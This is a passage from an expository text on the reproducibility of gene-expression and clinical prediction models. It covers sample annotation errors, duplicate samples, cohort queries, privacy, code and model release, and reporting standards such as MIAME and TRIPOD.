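The sample column holds each sample's accession number from a public repository such as GEO, which leads to the raw file. The data file should use the same numbers as column headings, so that a program can match the two files by name instead of by position. Baggerly and Coombes list the lack of a link between data and annotation files among the common causes of error. In one microarray study they examined, leaving out three raw files had probably shifted most of the sample names by three places. In a data set for a 2002 analysis competition, somebody had deleted one spreadsheet cell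 and moved the rest of the column up, which mislabelled about a third of the data.

Patients need their own column because one patient can supply several samples. The paper on *DupChecker*, a program that searches for copied data, notes that the same sample can also have several accession numbers in GEO, so different numbers don't guarantee different samples.

The table should give the outcome in words, because a 0 or a 1 can mean either class. The measurement behind the label, here the shrinkage, should be next to it so that readers can apply the paper's rule themselves. If the rule uses more than one measurement, such as a scan and a date of relapse, each needs its own column.

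For cross-validated results, the set column should give the part of the data that each sample fell into. This is more reliable than giving a random seed, which often regenerates the split only in the same version of the same program. The split is only useful if the held-out samples played no part in building the predictor in that round. The Institute of Medicine committee describes studies that used all the samples to pick the genes most closely associated with the outcome and only then started cross-validation. The held-out samples had already influenced the choice of genes, so the error rates came out far too low. The committee names the early work on MammaPrint, a breast cancer test, as an example. Authors can show that they avoided this error by publishing the genes they selected in each round.

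Excluded samples stay in the table because a team can raise its accuracy by dropping patients. If a predictor is right for 14 of 20 test patients, its accuracy is 70 percent. If the team then excludes four of the six failures, citing poor data quality, accuracy rises to 14 of 16, or 88 percent. The committee therefore considers it essential that whoever judges data quality does not know the patients' outcomes. In the Duke group's study of drug combinations, Baggerly and Coombes found that roughly half of the samples in the first block of microarray runs were missing from the final analysis.

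### Five checks

The invented table matches the paper's counts of ten analysed rows, five responders and five non-responders. Counting patient IDs as well as rows shows that it has only nine different patients, because P03 appears twice.

Patient P03 is in both the training set (as S-103) and the test set (as S-108). A predictor can classify S-108 correctly because it was trained on the same tumour, so the result doesn't show how well it works on new patients. The Institute of Medicine committee found that training and confirmation samples had also overlapped at some point in the development of two commercial tests, MammaPrint and AlloMap (a blood test for heart transplant patients).

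**Duplicates by correlation.** If the table had listed S-108 under a new patient number, only the measurements could have revealed the duplicate. A reader can look for such duplicates by correlating every pair of columns in the data file, which means 45 pairs for ten samples. Copies of one file correlate at almost exactly 1, which is how Baggerly and Coombes found the repeated leukaemia patients at Duke. Two separate measurements of one tumour correlate less closely, so the reader must choose a threshold and check the pairs above it.

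**Checking labels against the original study.** S-109 shrank by 38 percent, which makes P08 a responder under the paper's own rule, but the table doesn't label P08 as one. Either the label or the shrinkage figure is wrong. A reader can find out which by looking up P08 in the records of the trial that treated the patient, provided the table uses that trial's patient numbers.

Comparing treatment with run date shows that the laboratory ran every drug A sample on 4 March and every drug B sample on 11 March, the same design fault as in the Duke combination study. Because each drug was run on only one date, no later correction can separate the effect of the drug from that of the day. Outcomes need the same check. The Institute of Medicine committee cites OvaCheck, a blood protein test for ovarian cancer. Even the parts of its readout that contained only noise could be used to distinguish cancer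 patients from healthy controls, a sign that the laboratory had handled the two groups differently.

The first two faults are enough to change the invented study's conclusion. Suppose the predictor gives the four test samples scores of 0.6, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4, in the order of the table. Both samples labelled as responders score above both labelled as non-responders, so the AUC is 1. Correcting the faults removes S-108 and relabels P08 as a responder. The responders then score 0.6 and 0.1, and the only non-responder scores 0.4. One of the two pairs of responder and non-responder is in the right order, so the AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

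### How often samples have the wrong label

Researchers can use gene expression data to check the recorded sex of each sample, because a few genes are active in only one sex. *Whose sample is it anyway?* (Toker, Feng and colleagues, 2016) did this for 70 public microarray studies with 4,160 samples from people of both sexes. It used XIST, which is active only in women, and KDM5D and RPS4Y1, which are on the Y chromosome and active only in men. A program sorted each study's samples into two groups by the activity of these genes, and the team compared the groups with the recorded sex.

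In 32 of the 70 studies (46 percent), at least one sample did not match its label. In total, 83 samples (2 percent) were mismatched. The team set aside another 34 samples whose sex genes did not clearly indicate a sex. Allowing for chance in the choice of studies, the team estimated with 99 percent confidence that at least 33 percent of studies are affected.

The errors were present before authors uploaded their data. Twelve of the affected papers gave enough detail to compare each sample with the repository, and all twelve matched it. Many others printed only totals, such as "10 males and nine females", so the repository held the only detailed record.

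A wrong entry for sex need not affect a predictor, but a swapped tube pairs one patient's outcome with another patient's gene data. To distinguish these errors, Toker and colleagues compared four laboratories that had analysed brain RNA from the same collection of people. A mistake in the shared records would have appeared in all four. But one laboratory had a single sex mismatch and another had five, all in different people, so tubes or files had probably been mixed up.

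The method misses any swap between two women or two men. Grinberg (2015), in *Erroneous sample annotation*, notes that it therefore detects only about half of all mix-ups in a data set with similar numbers of each sex. If most of the 83 mismatches were mix-ups, the true rate is closer to 4 percent than to 2. Grinberg was reporting on a survey by Lohr and colleagues, which used a similar method on 45 data sets covering 4,913 patients and found annotation errors in 40 percent of the data sets.

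Methods that don't depend on sex find similar rates of mislabelling, though on little data. *reGenotyper* matched gene activity to genetic make-up and found strong evidence of mislabelling in 4 of 208 worm lines and 2 of 96 mouse lines, but in none of the yeast strains it examined. *RNA2HLA* identifies people by their HLA genes, immune genes that differ greatly from person to person. It found mislabelled samples in two of the four published RNA sequencing data sets used to test it. One of the two came from a study that deliberately infected 80 healthy adults with a *Salmonella* strain. Six of its samples were assigned to the wrong participants, and two of those six were used in an analysis that produced a diagnostic gene signature.

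Toker and colleagues acknowledge that mislabelling 2% of samples will rarely overturn a large study's findings, but they also found other faults, such as undocumented batch effects, in many of the affected data sets. A mismatch, which can be detected with only three genes, is therefore a reason to check the rest of the sample table.

### Hidden duplicates

Researchers often reuse tumour samples in later studies, and each study deposits its own copy of the data. Anyone who trains a predictor on one public data set and tests it on another can therefore be testing it on patients used for training. Suppose 20 of 100 test samples are copies of training samples, and the predictor is right for all 20 but for only 60 percent of the rest. Its reported accuracy will be 68 percent.

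In *The Doppelgänger Effect*, Waldron, Riester and colleagues (2016) searched for duplicate samples in collections covering dozens of data sets and thousands of ovarian, breast, bladder and colorectal tumours. They compared gene activity profiles, so they could match samples even when one laboratory had used microarrays and another RNA sequencing. More than half of the studies contained probable duplicates. Some matches were between studies from different continents or published years apart, and some were within The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large US collection of tumour data.

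Plain correlation can miss most duplicate samples from different laboratories, because technical differences between laboratories lower the correlation. Bioconductor's *doppelgangR vignette*, a guide to the software that Waldron and colleagues released, demonstrates this on two Japanese ovarian cancer data sets. The program finds 43 duplicate pairs with batch correction and only 4 without it.

Other teams have come across duplicates while cleaning data for their own purposes:

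- *Uncovering hidden duplicated content in public transcriptomics data* (2013) reports that duplication affected about 14 percent of the data its team had collected from two repositories.
- *Patterns of Immune Infiltration in Breast Cancer and Their Clinical Implications* combined 56 studies and removed 1,126 replicates, about 9 percent of the total. Shared accession numbers identified 697 of them, and an earlier group's list identified 181. The last 248 turned up only because their data correlated at 0.99 or more with another sample from the same centre.
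- *Characterization of aberrant pathways across human cancers* dropped 155 duplicate or bad samples out of 2,365 from TCGA. Two of the patient numbers were attached to many different cancers, which would make sense if they belonged to control material that the laboratories ran alongside the tumours.

High similarity does not prove that two samples came from one patient. The Bioconductor guide says that its method suits tissues where two patients normally differ more than two measurements of one patient do, as in cancers with heavily altered genomes. Bacterial data from stool may not meet that condition. *Detecting and mitigating doppelgänger bias in microbiome data* found 8 near-identical pairs among 112 samples in one data set on inflammatory bowel disease, 27 among 1,041 in another, and none among 44 in a data set on colorectal cancer. Unlike correlations, a patient column in the sample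 list can show whether those pairs are copies, repeat samples or samples from two people with similar bacteria.

### In hospital records, the query is the sample list

Many predictors use hospital records rather than tissue, and their developers select patients with a database query. Because the query determines who is in the study, a paper that describes it loosely has not published its sample list.

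Small choices in the query can change the dataset. Suppose 1,000 patients are admitted to intensive care and 100 die in hospital. Of the 1,000, 150 have two intensive care stays during the same hospital admission, and 40 of those 150 die. A query that returns one row per patient gives a death rate of 10 percent, while one that returns one row per stay gives 140 deaths in 1,150 rows, or 12.2 percent. Splitting the stays at random will also put some patients in both the training set and the test set.

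Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), in *Reproducibility in critical care*, tested how well published descriptions of such queries work. They tried to select the same patients as 28 earlier studies by following the text of each paper. The studies included 38 experiments in predicting death, and all used MIMIC, a database of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital that many research groups share.

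In half of the experiments, the rebuilt cohort was at least 25 percent larger or smaller than the published one. The largest gap was between 10,202 patients in the paper and 21,969 in the rebuilt cohort. The rebuilt cohorts were usually larger, which suggests that the original teams had applied exclusions they did not mention. Only 3 of the 28 papers had openly available code.

Some papers probably left out exclusion criteria that seemed too obvious to write down. One study reported a 12.1 percent rate of death within a year of leaving hospital, but the rate in the rebuilt cohort was 24.6 percent. Johnson and colleagues think the original researchers had excluded patients who died before discharge. Other descriptions were ambiguous. "Medical intensive care patients" could mean patients in the medical unit's beds or patients under the care of its doctors, and these groups differ because hospitals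 sometimes put patients in another unit's beds. The team found "at least 1 heart rate observation" a far more useful description than "excluded patients missing data".

Matching the number of patients is not enough either. Johnson and colleagues describe one cohort, originally documented in a doctoral thesis, as among the most faithfully rebuilt, with 10,696 patients against the original 10,066. But their tables give a death rate of 17.0 percent in the original and 6.35 percent in the rebuilt version, so the two teams evidently selected different patients or counted deaths differently. Four other experiments used a ready-made set of 4,000 stays from a 2012 competition. Their sizes matched the originals exactly, and their death rates were within half a percentage point wherever the original papers reported one.

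The differences also make it hard to tell which models are better. A standard method with simple inputs equalled or beat the best published AUC in 82 percent of comparisons, but on different patients, so the result doesn't prove that the published models were poor.

The test was somewhat unfair to the original authors. Johnson and colleagues did not contact them, and used a newer version of MIMIC, which records admission times slightly differently, to rebuild studies based on an older one. But they left out two studies whose criteria they could not apply at all, which makes the overall result look better than it was.

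Since then, researchers have mostly responded by sharing code. Johnson, Stone and colleagues (2017), in *The MIMIC Code Repository*, describe a common collection of code for studies that use the database. Wang, McDermott and colleagues, in *MIMIC-Extract*, offer an open program that turns the raw records into a standard form for prediction. *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* releases its code because a cohort is difficult to specify fully in text. However, Zhu, Xie and Wang (2026), in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, cite the 2017 reconstruction study but offer their own code only on request.

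Authors should publish the query, the version of the database and the list of stay numbers that the query returned. The list is the quickest way to check a rebuilt sample, because a reader who runs the query and gets 300 extra stays can see which ones they are and work out which condition caused the difference.

### When patient data can't be public

US privacy law allows authors to publish some patient data, though many will object that it doesn't. The Institute of Medicine committee explained in 2012 that researchers generally need a patient's authorisation to share identifiable health records, but not records with the identifying details removed. Genetic data are harder to share safely because a DNA sequence can itself identify a person. Raw RNA sequencing files can too. The HLA method that caught the mislabelled samples works because these files contain enough genetic detail to tell people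 apart.

The objection is sound for such files, but it applies to less of the sample table than authors tend to assume. Authors can replace patient numbers with codes that mean nothing outside the study, and run dates with batch numbers. If the remaining details might still identify someone, such as the only patient with a rare cancer, authors can publish part of the table and restrict access to the rest. There are four ways to let others check the work without making the data public.

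Controlled access lets outsiders do the most. The US repository dbGaP lets anyone download study documents and summary figures, but researchers need permission to see coded data on individual patients. With permission they can refit the predictor, reproduce its AUC and run all five checks. Approval takes time, so a journal reviewer with two weeks may not get access before the review is due.

Authors can also publish identifiers without data. Anyone with access to the MIMIC database can retrieve the exact sample from a list of stay numbers, though the list is of little use without that access. Even a bare list allows some checks, as the Duke team's replacement list for doxorubicin did. But if the records are not in a repository, outsiders can do little more than count the identifiers and look for repeats.

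Toy data, a small or artificial set in the same format as the real one, lets readers check whether the code runs and gives the expected output. Zhu and colleagues used the public demonstration version of eICU, a multi-hospital intensive care database, for this. Synthetic data also imitate the statistical patterns of the real patients. They are useful for testing a method against a known answer. The microbiome study, for example, planted duplicates in a simulated data set to see whether its program would find them. Neither kind can confirm a published AUC, and neither will contain the real study's swapped tubes unless someone copies them in.

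The fourth way is to leave the data where they are and let outsiders send code. The hospital runs the script and returns only summary statistics, such as an AUC or the number of sample pairs that correlate above 0.99. This can reproduce results and run most of the checks without releasing any records, but the hospital has to inspect the output before sending it, because a statistic computed from one person can reveal that person's data. Outsiders also have to trust whoever holds the file, because rerunning a script does not expose altered labels like those at Duke. A trial's own statistics office would be a better host than the authors, because it holds the original records.

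## Releasing code, trained models and the software environment

When a predictor is too large to print as a formula, readers depend on the developers' files and on the programs that open them. These must work on the readers' own computers. A hospital that agrees to run an outsider's script on its records has the same problem.

### Why a forest does not fit on a page

The scoring rule of the 21-gene test fits in one table. A random forest takes far more space because each of its trees is a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether gene A reads above 7.2, that lead each patient to one of many end points. A tree with 30 end points has 29 questions, so a forest of 500 such trees has 14,500. Printing the gene, threshold and position of each question would take 290 pages at 50 questions per page, and scoring one patient by hand would mean following a path through each of the 500 trees.

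Neural networks are usually even larger. A network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. A small network with 1,000 genes as inputs, one layer of 100 units and one output has 100,201 weights and constants. Networks that analyze medical images often have millions.

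Many papers report the settings instead, such as the number of trees and the number of genes the program tries at each question. Boulesteix and colleagues consider the settings and the name of the software a good starting point, but say these usually aren't enough for a reader to derive the same predictor. One reason is that the program draws patients at random for each tree and considers a random selection of genes at each question.

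Suppose 52 percent of an unlimited number of trees would classify a patient as a responder. In forests of 500 trees, that share has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, so nearly one forest in five would classify the patient as a non-responder. With 50,000 trees, this patient's class would practically never change, but the file would be 100 times as large.

Lists of settings are also rarely complete, because programs have many settings that users leave at their defaults, and the defaults can differ between programs and versions. Boulesteix and colleagues call listing them all tedious and often much worse than giving the code. In their experience, many medical journals find such detail too technical, and including it makes rejection more likely. Settings can be enough if the data come with them. One team in their survey had used Weka, which can be run without writing code,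 and shared its data, settings and random seed.

### Four ways to release a predictor

Boulesteix and colleagues set out four ways to release a predictor that can't be printed. They suit different tasks and different readers.

| Release | Apply | Refit | Reproduce the paper's results | How long it is likely to last | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model file | Yes | No | Only with the test data | Until new versions of the program can't read it | People who know the program |
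| Data plus code | Yes, after running the code | Yes | Yes | The text stays readable, but the code may stop running within years | People who can program |
| Online tool | Yes | No | Hardly ever | As long as somebody runs the website | Anyone, including doctors |
| Interchange format | Yes | No | Only with the test data | Probably longer than a model file, because it isn't tied to one program | People who know the format |

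Developers who train a random forest in R, a free statistics program, can save the trained model as a file and post it. Users can then load the file and get predictions for new patients without repeating a long computation. The developers have to document the name, type and coding of every input. If they coded women as 1 and a user codes men as 1, the model will still run but return wrong scores. Boulesteix and colleagues suggest posting toy data with the model. Users can't adapt a model file, so a hospital that doesn't measure one of the genes can't use it to rebuild the forest without that gene. R's archive permanently keeps old versions of the program and its packages, which helps if newer versions can't open the file.

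**Data plus code.** Publishing both lets a hospital whose data lack one of the genes refit the predictor without it. Readers can also look up details that the paper left out, such as how the developers estimated the error rate. This is the only one of the four options that serves all three tasks, but it is impossible when the developers are not allowed to share the data.

An online tool lets a doctor enter a patient's values and get a predicted risk. One such tool predicts whether patients will need a blood transfusion after a procedure to open blocked heart arteries. Its makers updated it after their paper appeared but kept the original calculator on the site, so readers can still use the version the paper describes. If makers replace the old version instead, users may not notice that the published accuracy was measured on the old one.

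Online access also ends when the owner withdraws the model. Many researchers now use commercial language models that run only on the company's computers. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) collected 8,931 mentions of the 50 most used language models from the abstracts of 5,242 papers. About 42 percent involved a model that its company had retired by the time of publication or planned to retire within two years. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was available from June 2024 to October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers that used it came out after its retirement. The problem is probably larger, because companies can also change a model without changing its name. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using models with downloadable weights for work that has to last, and archiving the weights with the paper.

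The Predictive Model Markup Language (PMML) is a text format for trained models that many programs can read and write. It can also store preprocessing steps, so one file can hold both the forest and the fixed means from the training data. Users need to know the format, which few doctors do.

The most useful combination to release is a model file with data and code. To measure how much each part helps, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, asked AI agents to reproduce one result from each of 100 papers from a machine learning conference. The best agent succeeded for 41 percent of the papers that came with code, data and trained weights. The best rate was 27 percent for papers without weights and 15 percent for papers without code. The three groups contained different papers, so some of the gap may come from the papers themselves. Stronger agents were available and would probably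 have raised all three rates.

### What a code release needs

Shared code often includes only part of what a reader needs. In *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research*, Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues (2026) examined 380 code repositories from papers on medical prediction models. They graded the repositories with a language model and checked its grades against human judgement on 35 of them. The grades matched fully on whether a licence or tests were present, and less well on whether the documentation was adequate.

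| Part of the release | What readers need it for | Share of repositories that had it |
|---|---|---|
| README file with the purpose and expected outputs | Knowing where to start | 52% |
| Modular, structured code | Finding and rerunning one step | 42% |
| Data or a sample of the data | Running the code at all | 37% |
| Licence | Permission to reuse the code | 35% |
| Package list with versions | Installing the same software | 22% |
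| Tests | Checking that the code works on their computer | 4% |
| Fixed random seed | Repeating the random steps | 64% of the 286 with random steps |

The scripts should run in a stated order from the raw files to the final figures, for example 01_read, 02_normalise, 03_train, 04_test and 05_figures, and one more script should run them all. File paths should be relative to the project folder, such as data/data.csv, so that the scripts still work when somebody copies the folder to another computer. A path like C:/Users/maria/study/data.csv works only on Maria's computer.

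The release needs a file listing the exact version of every package (an add-on program that a script loads), including the packages that those packages depend on. Software can write this file automatically. Listing only the packages that the script names may not be enough, because installing one of them may also install an incompatible newest version of a package it depends on.

A container goes further and packs the operating system, programs and packages into one file that runs on other computers. Docker is the best-known software for this. Authors can publish the recipe for the container, the finished container (called an image) or both. The recipe is short and readable, but building from it downloads the packages again, possibly in newer versions if the recipe doesn't fix them. The image keeps the copies that the authors used.

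Under copyright law, readers generally may not adapt or share code that has no licence, even if anyone can download it. Authors can give this permission by choosing a standard open-source licence and copying its text into the code folder.

Most authors post their code on GitHub, a website for developing software, where the owner can change or delete it at any time. Sounack and colleagues found 447 links, of which 83 percent led to GitHub. In all, 38 links to supported sites did not open, usually because the repository was private or the address was wrong. An archive such as Zenodo stores a fixed copy and gives it a digital object identifier (DOI), which still works if the address changes. A paper should cite the DOI of the version that produced its results.

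A test case can be as small as one patient. For the two-gene predictor with weights of 0.8 and −0.5, it could consist of raw readings of 512 for POPDC1 and 90.5 for ADISSP, and an expected probability of 0.289. A user whose program takes natural logarithms instead of base 2 will get 0.108 and know something is wrong. If the authors also publish the intermediate values, here logarithms of 9.0 and 6.5 and inputs of 2.0 and 1.0, the user can see that the error is in the first step. Users still have to compare their results with the published values. The most common mistake by the agents that Salunkhe and colleagues tested was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

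### Why a seed may not be enough

A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, but a program may use that sequence differently on another computer or in another version. In 2019, R changed how it turns random numbers into a random selection. If a script uses the seed 123 to choose five of ten patients for training, older versions of R choose patients 3, 8, 4, 7 and 6, and newer versions choose 3, 10, 2, 8 and 6. Two of the five training patients therefore differ between versions, although the script and the seed are the same.

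Small edits to a project have similar effects. Programs select patients by row number, so sorting the table by name instead of by date puts different patients in the training set. An extra step that uses random numbers, such as a plot that randomly offsets its points, changes every later random draw. In Python, several packages have their own random number generators, and setting the seed of one does not set the others. If eight processors grow trees in parallel from one shared sequence of random numbers, the numbers each tree gets depend on which processor is faster.

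Rounding can change results even without random numbers. Computers round after every addition, so the order matters. Adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right usually gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Most teams train neural networks on graphics processors, which add many numbers at once in an order that can vary from run to run. Training repeats such sums many thousands of times, each time starting from the last result, so two runs can end with noticeably different weights.

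Developers can make training repeatable on one machine with special settings, which usually slow it down, but they can't guarantee the same result on another machine. They can publish the trained model and the list of training patients so that nobody has to regenerate either. They can also train the predictor with, say, 20 random seeds and report the range of results. If the AUC runs from 0.81 to 0.85, a reader can count 0.83 as a reproduction but not 0.70. The range also shows whether the developers reported an unusually lucky seed.

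### What happens when others run the code

Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, ran the largest test of shared biomedical code. A Jupyter notebook is a file that combines code, notes and the code's results, so a program can rerun it and compare the new results with the saved ones. In March 2023 the researchers searched PubMed Central for articles that mentioned both Jupyter and GitHub, and downloaded every notebook they could find. Their software then automatically installed the packages that the authors had listed, ran the notebooks and compared the results.

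| Stage | Notebooks left |
|---|---|
| Downloaded | 27,271 |
| Written in Python | 22,578 |
| Authors had listed the packages | 15,817 |
| All listed packages installed | 10,388 |
| Ran without an error | 1,203 |
| Gave the same results as before | 879 |

Of the notebooks whose packages installed, only 12 percent ran to the end, and 8 percent gave the original results. In more than 6,500 cases, a notebook stopped because a package was missing or would not load, usually one that the authors had not listed. About 1,250 stopped because a data file was missing or its path was wrong. The articles also linked to 122 repositories that were no longer available, including all 49 that had been missing in the researchers' first run in 2021.

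These figures don't mean that 92 percent of the papers are irreproducible, because the software stopped at errors that a person might fix in a minute, such as a wrong path. Many notebooks also had little to do with a paper's main results, and 114 had names that began with "Untitled". But 324 of the 1,203 notebooks that ran did not reproduce the original results.

Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026), in *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, then tested whether containers would help. They took 443 of the notebooks, from 116 repositories, and used software to infer each repository's packages from its code and build it a container. This solved the installation problem in 64 of the 96 repositories that had one. But only 59 notebooks ran without an error, and 15 (3.4 percent) matched the original in every cell. Missing packages and missing files were still the most common errors.

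The test shows the limits of containers built afterwards. The code names packages but rarely their versions, so the software had to guess them, and it used Python 3.10 even for notebooks from the time of Python 2.7. A container that the authors make on the day they produce their results avoids this problem, but it can't supply a data file they left out or a password for an online service. The team also found commands that can change the output from run to run, such as random draws or the current time, in a quarter of the notebooks. Fewer notebooks probably have this problem, because the search flagged any use of random numbers, even in notebooks that set a seed.

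Studies of other collections found similar results. Saju, Holtdirk and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Reproducibility of R Code Supplements on OSF*, tested R scripts from social science and psychology. The scripts had disappeared from 32 of the 296 projects, and 261 of the remaining 264 had no file listing the packages. Of 460 scripts, 119 (26 percent) ran to the end in containers built by the team's software. *Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility* (2026) found that 26 percent of 12,106 notebooks from Kaggle, a machine learning competition website, still reproduced their results with current software.

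Estimates of how many medical papers with both shared code and shared data are reproducible range from 17 to 82 percent, according to *Improving reproducibility of data analysis and code in medical research*. The estimates probably differ partly because some of the people who ran the code were willing to do more work than others.

AI agents have made that work much easier. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the code and data of 39 studies, 16 of them medical, without instructions for installing the software. The best agent got all 39 right, and several others missed only one. In a small randomised trial on 20 papers from machine learning and social science, people who worked with an agent finished in less than half the time. But somebody had already run the code of all 39 studies successfully, so the agents were not tested on releases with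 missing parts.

AI coding agents can correct a file path or update a package, but they can't recreate patient data. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) lists the obstacles in a set of shared projects, including fixed paths, outdated packages, undeclared libraries, commercial software that the agent did not have and missing input data. With the data for each paper available, an agent described by Dickerson and Lam (2026) in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* reproduced 77 percent of 2,190 separate claims from 20 papers based on a US cancer registry.

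### The dispute over withheld code

In 2012 the journal *Nature* did not require authors to release their code, but expected a description detailed enough for others to write their own. Critics replied that a description in ordinary language can nearly always be turned into several different programs. "We averaged the probes and took logarithms", for example, does not specify which step came first. Programmers also make roughly one to ten mistakes per thousand lines, and a description of what the program should do doesn't reveal them. The critics accepted that released code might still give different numbers on another machine, but argued that without the code nobody can find out why.

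Only three of the 20 most-cited journals required authors to share their code at the time. Many scientists who withheld their code had no commercial reason. Some had taught themselves to program and were embarrassed by their untidy scripts, and others feared that colleagues would adapt their work without giving credit.

Commercial reasons for withholding code matter more for predictors, because a successful one can become a test that laboratories sell. Patents give inventors a reason to delay releasing code until they have filed, but not to withhold it for good. Inventors can lose their rights in many countries if they publish before applying, but the application itself has to describe the invention, and the patent office publishes it. Oncotype DX has patents, and its developers still printed the complete formula. Open-source licences also allow commercial use, and US law lets universities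 patent inventions from publicly funded research. A company without a patent has a stronger reason for secrecy, because competitors can copy whatever it publishes. The 2012 critics accepted commercial exceptions but wanted journals to label each paper with how much of its code the authors had released.

The best-known dispute began in January 2020, when a Google team reported in *Nature* that its AI system outperformed radiologists in some tests of breast cancer screening. The system consisted of three neural networks that analysed mammograms. The team did not release the code, which it said had "a large number of dependencies on internal tooling, infrastructure and hardware". It said its written description was detailed enough for others to repeat the work with public software.

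Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, disagreed. They listed six basic training settings for each of the three networks, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Of the 16 settings that applied, eight were missing and one was unclear. The paper also left out the settings for the random changes the team made to the training images. Haibe-Kains and colleagues wanted the team to release the code even if outsiders could not run it, with small artificial examples or public images to show how it worked. If the scans had to stay private, the team could publish the system's predictions and the true labels, and let some independent researchers see the rest. They wrote that without these materials the paper was a "promotion of a closed technology".

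The Google team, McKinney, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2020), answered in the same issue with *Reply to: Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*. They argued that releasing medical data widely changes the balance of risks and benefits for patients, so institutions have to be careful about when and how they do it. They said this is why large sets of medical images with breast cancer outcomes are rarely public. According to iStart's *Google's AI cancer-spotting claims under microscope*, they also wanted to protect the AI from attacks.

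These reasons apply to different materials. Patient privacy is a good reason to withhold the scans, and Haibe-Kains and colleagues accepted that some data can't be public. The risk of attacks applies mainly to the trained model, because someone who has it can search for small changes to an image that reverse the model's answer. Neither is a reason to withhold the training code. Outsiders could not have run the code because it depended on Google's own systems, but they could have read it and looked up the eight missing settings.

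Releasing the trained model can also expose patients' data, sometimes through carelessness. In R, the standard function for logistic regression stores a copy of the training data in its result, so posting the saved object also publishes the patients' records. Some predictors, such as the gene-pair program by Eriksson and colleagues, need the stored training data to work.

A model can reveal who was in the study even if it stores no patient records. In a random forest, each tree trains on about 63 percent of the patients, and a fully grown tree nearly always predicts the recorded class for those patients. If the trees that did not train on a certain patient are right 60 percent of the time, then about 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.6 = 85 percent of all the trees vote for that patient's recorded class, compared with about 60 percent for a similar person from outside the study. Someone who already has a person's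 gene readings could use this difference to guess that the person took part, and if everyone in the study had cancer, that reveals the diagnosis.

To protect patients' privacy, Haibe-Kains and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that leaving out any one patient would barely change the model. The noise lowers accuracy, especially when there are few patients, as in most gene expression studies. Developers can also share the model file only with researchers who agree not to try to identify anyone.

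By 2026 some journals had become much stricter about code. *npj Digital Medicine* may decline a paper if important code is unavailable, and 16 of its 28 prediction papers in a survey by Sounack and colleagues shared their code. At *Nature Communications*, which also gives authors guidance on sharing code, 10 of 14 did. But only 12 percent of all 3,967 papers in the survey shared code, and the rate for 2025 was 16 percent. Of the 71 journals with more than ten papers in the survey, 17 had none that shared code. Sounack and colleagues are using these results to prepare TRIPOD-Code, a reporting guideline for code.

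Dependence on internal systems is also a weaker reason to withhold code now that agents can adapt working code to other computers in a few hours or less. They do much worse with only a written description, as the 15 percent rate for papers without code suggests. A team that builds a predictor on a commercial language model can publish its prompts, settings and all of its own code, but only the company that owns the model can release it.

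## What the reporting standards require

Since 2001, several groups have written lists of what to publish, each for a different kind of paper. Authors can use them to decide what to release, and reviewers can check submissions against them. The current list for predictors meant for patients is TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline from 2024. Authors can meet most of it with descriptions alone, which are often not enough to rebuild a predictor. The other standards help mainly by showing which files to add.

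### Standards for data and for single markers

The oldest standard covers the data that predictors start from. A society of microarray researchers proposed MIAME, the Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment, so that others could interpret microarray data easily and verify the results independently, as *Minimum information about a microarray experiment (MIAME)* (2001) explains. FGED Society, the later name of the group that maintained it, has since closed, but the standard remains in use. Its six main elements are:

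- the raw data file for each chip
- the normalised data behind the paper's conclusions
- a description of each sample, such as the tissue and the dose of a drug
- the design of the experiment, including which file belongs to which sample
- the identifiers of the probes on the chip
- the laboratory and data processing methods, including the normalisation

A deposit that meets all six MIAME elements gives a reader the raw material for refitting a predictor. The fourth element would have spared Baggerly and Coombes much of their work on the Duke doxorubicin table, which had no sample names. But MIAME has no element for weights, cutpoints or the division into training and test sets, because it is a standard for experiments and many microarray experiments produce no predictor. Authors can also meet its normalisation requirement by naming the method, such as RMA, without publishing the fitted probe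 values.

The same society proposed a version for RNA sequencing, called MINSEQE, according to *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME)* (Brazma, 2009). Most authors meet either standard by depositing their data in GEO. Compliance depends on the content of a submission, not on its format or route, according to *GEO and MIAME* from NCBI, the US agency that runs the archive. A reviewer who sees a GEO accession number therefore still has to open the record and look at the sample descriptions.

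REMARK is a guideline for studies that link a tumour marker to patients' prognosis. It appeared in 2005 because many such studies were poorly reported, according to the Institute of Medicine committee. Authors who follow REMARK describe the laboratory method in detail, explain how they chose any cutpoint and report the estimated effect of the marker and of every other variable in the final model.

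That is nearly enough to apply a simple predictor, but a survival model also needs its baseline curve. The first TRIPOD guideline for prediction models came out in 2015. Its developers considered REMARK one of the two existing guidelines closest to their subject, but found none entirely suitable (*Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*).

### The lists that followed the Duke case

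In 2010 Baggerly wrote a letter to *Nature* under the title "Disclose all data in publications". EASE's *Disclosing all data*, a notice for science editors, presented it as a question about whether journals have a duty to keep research reproducible. A year later he and Coombes listed five things that journals should require before they publish a study of this kind. The Institute of Medicine committee quotes the list:

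1. the raw data
2. the code that turns the raw data into the results
3. evidence of where the raw data came from, so that others can check the labels
4. a written description of every step that a script can't carry out
5. the analysis plan, if the researchers wrote one in advance

These items appear to respond to the Duke case. The third addresses reversed labels and repeated patients, and the fourth would cover a gene list corrected by hand. The list does not include the finished predictor. Someone with the data and code can derive it again, but can't compare the result with the original unless the paper also provides the weights or the model file.

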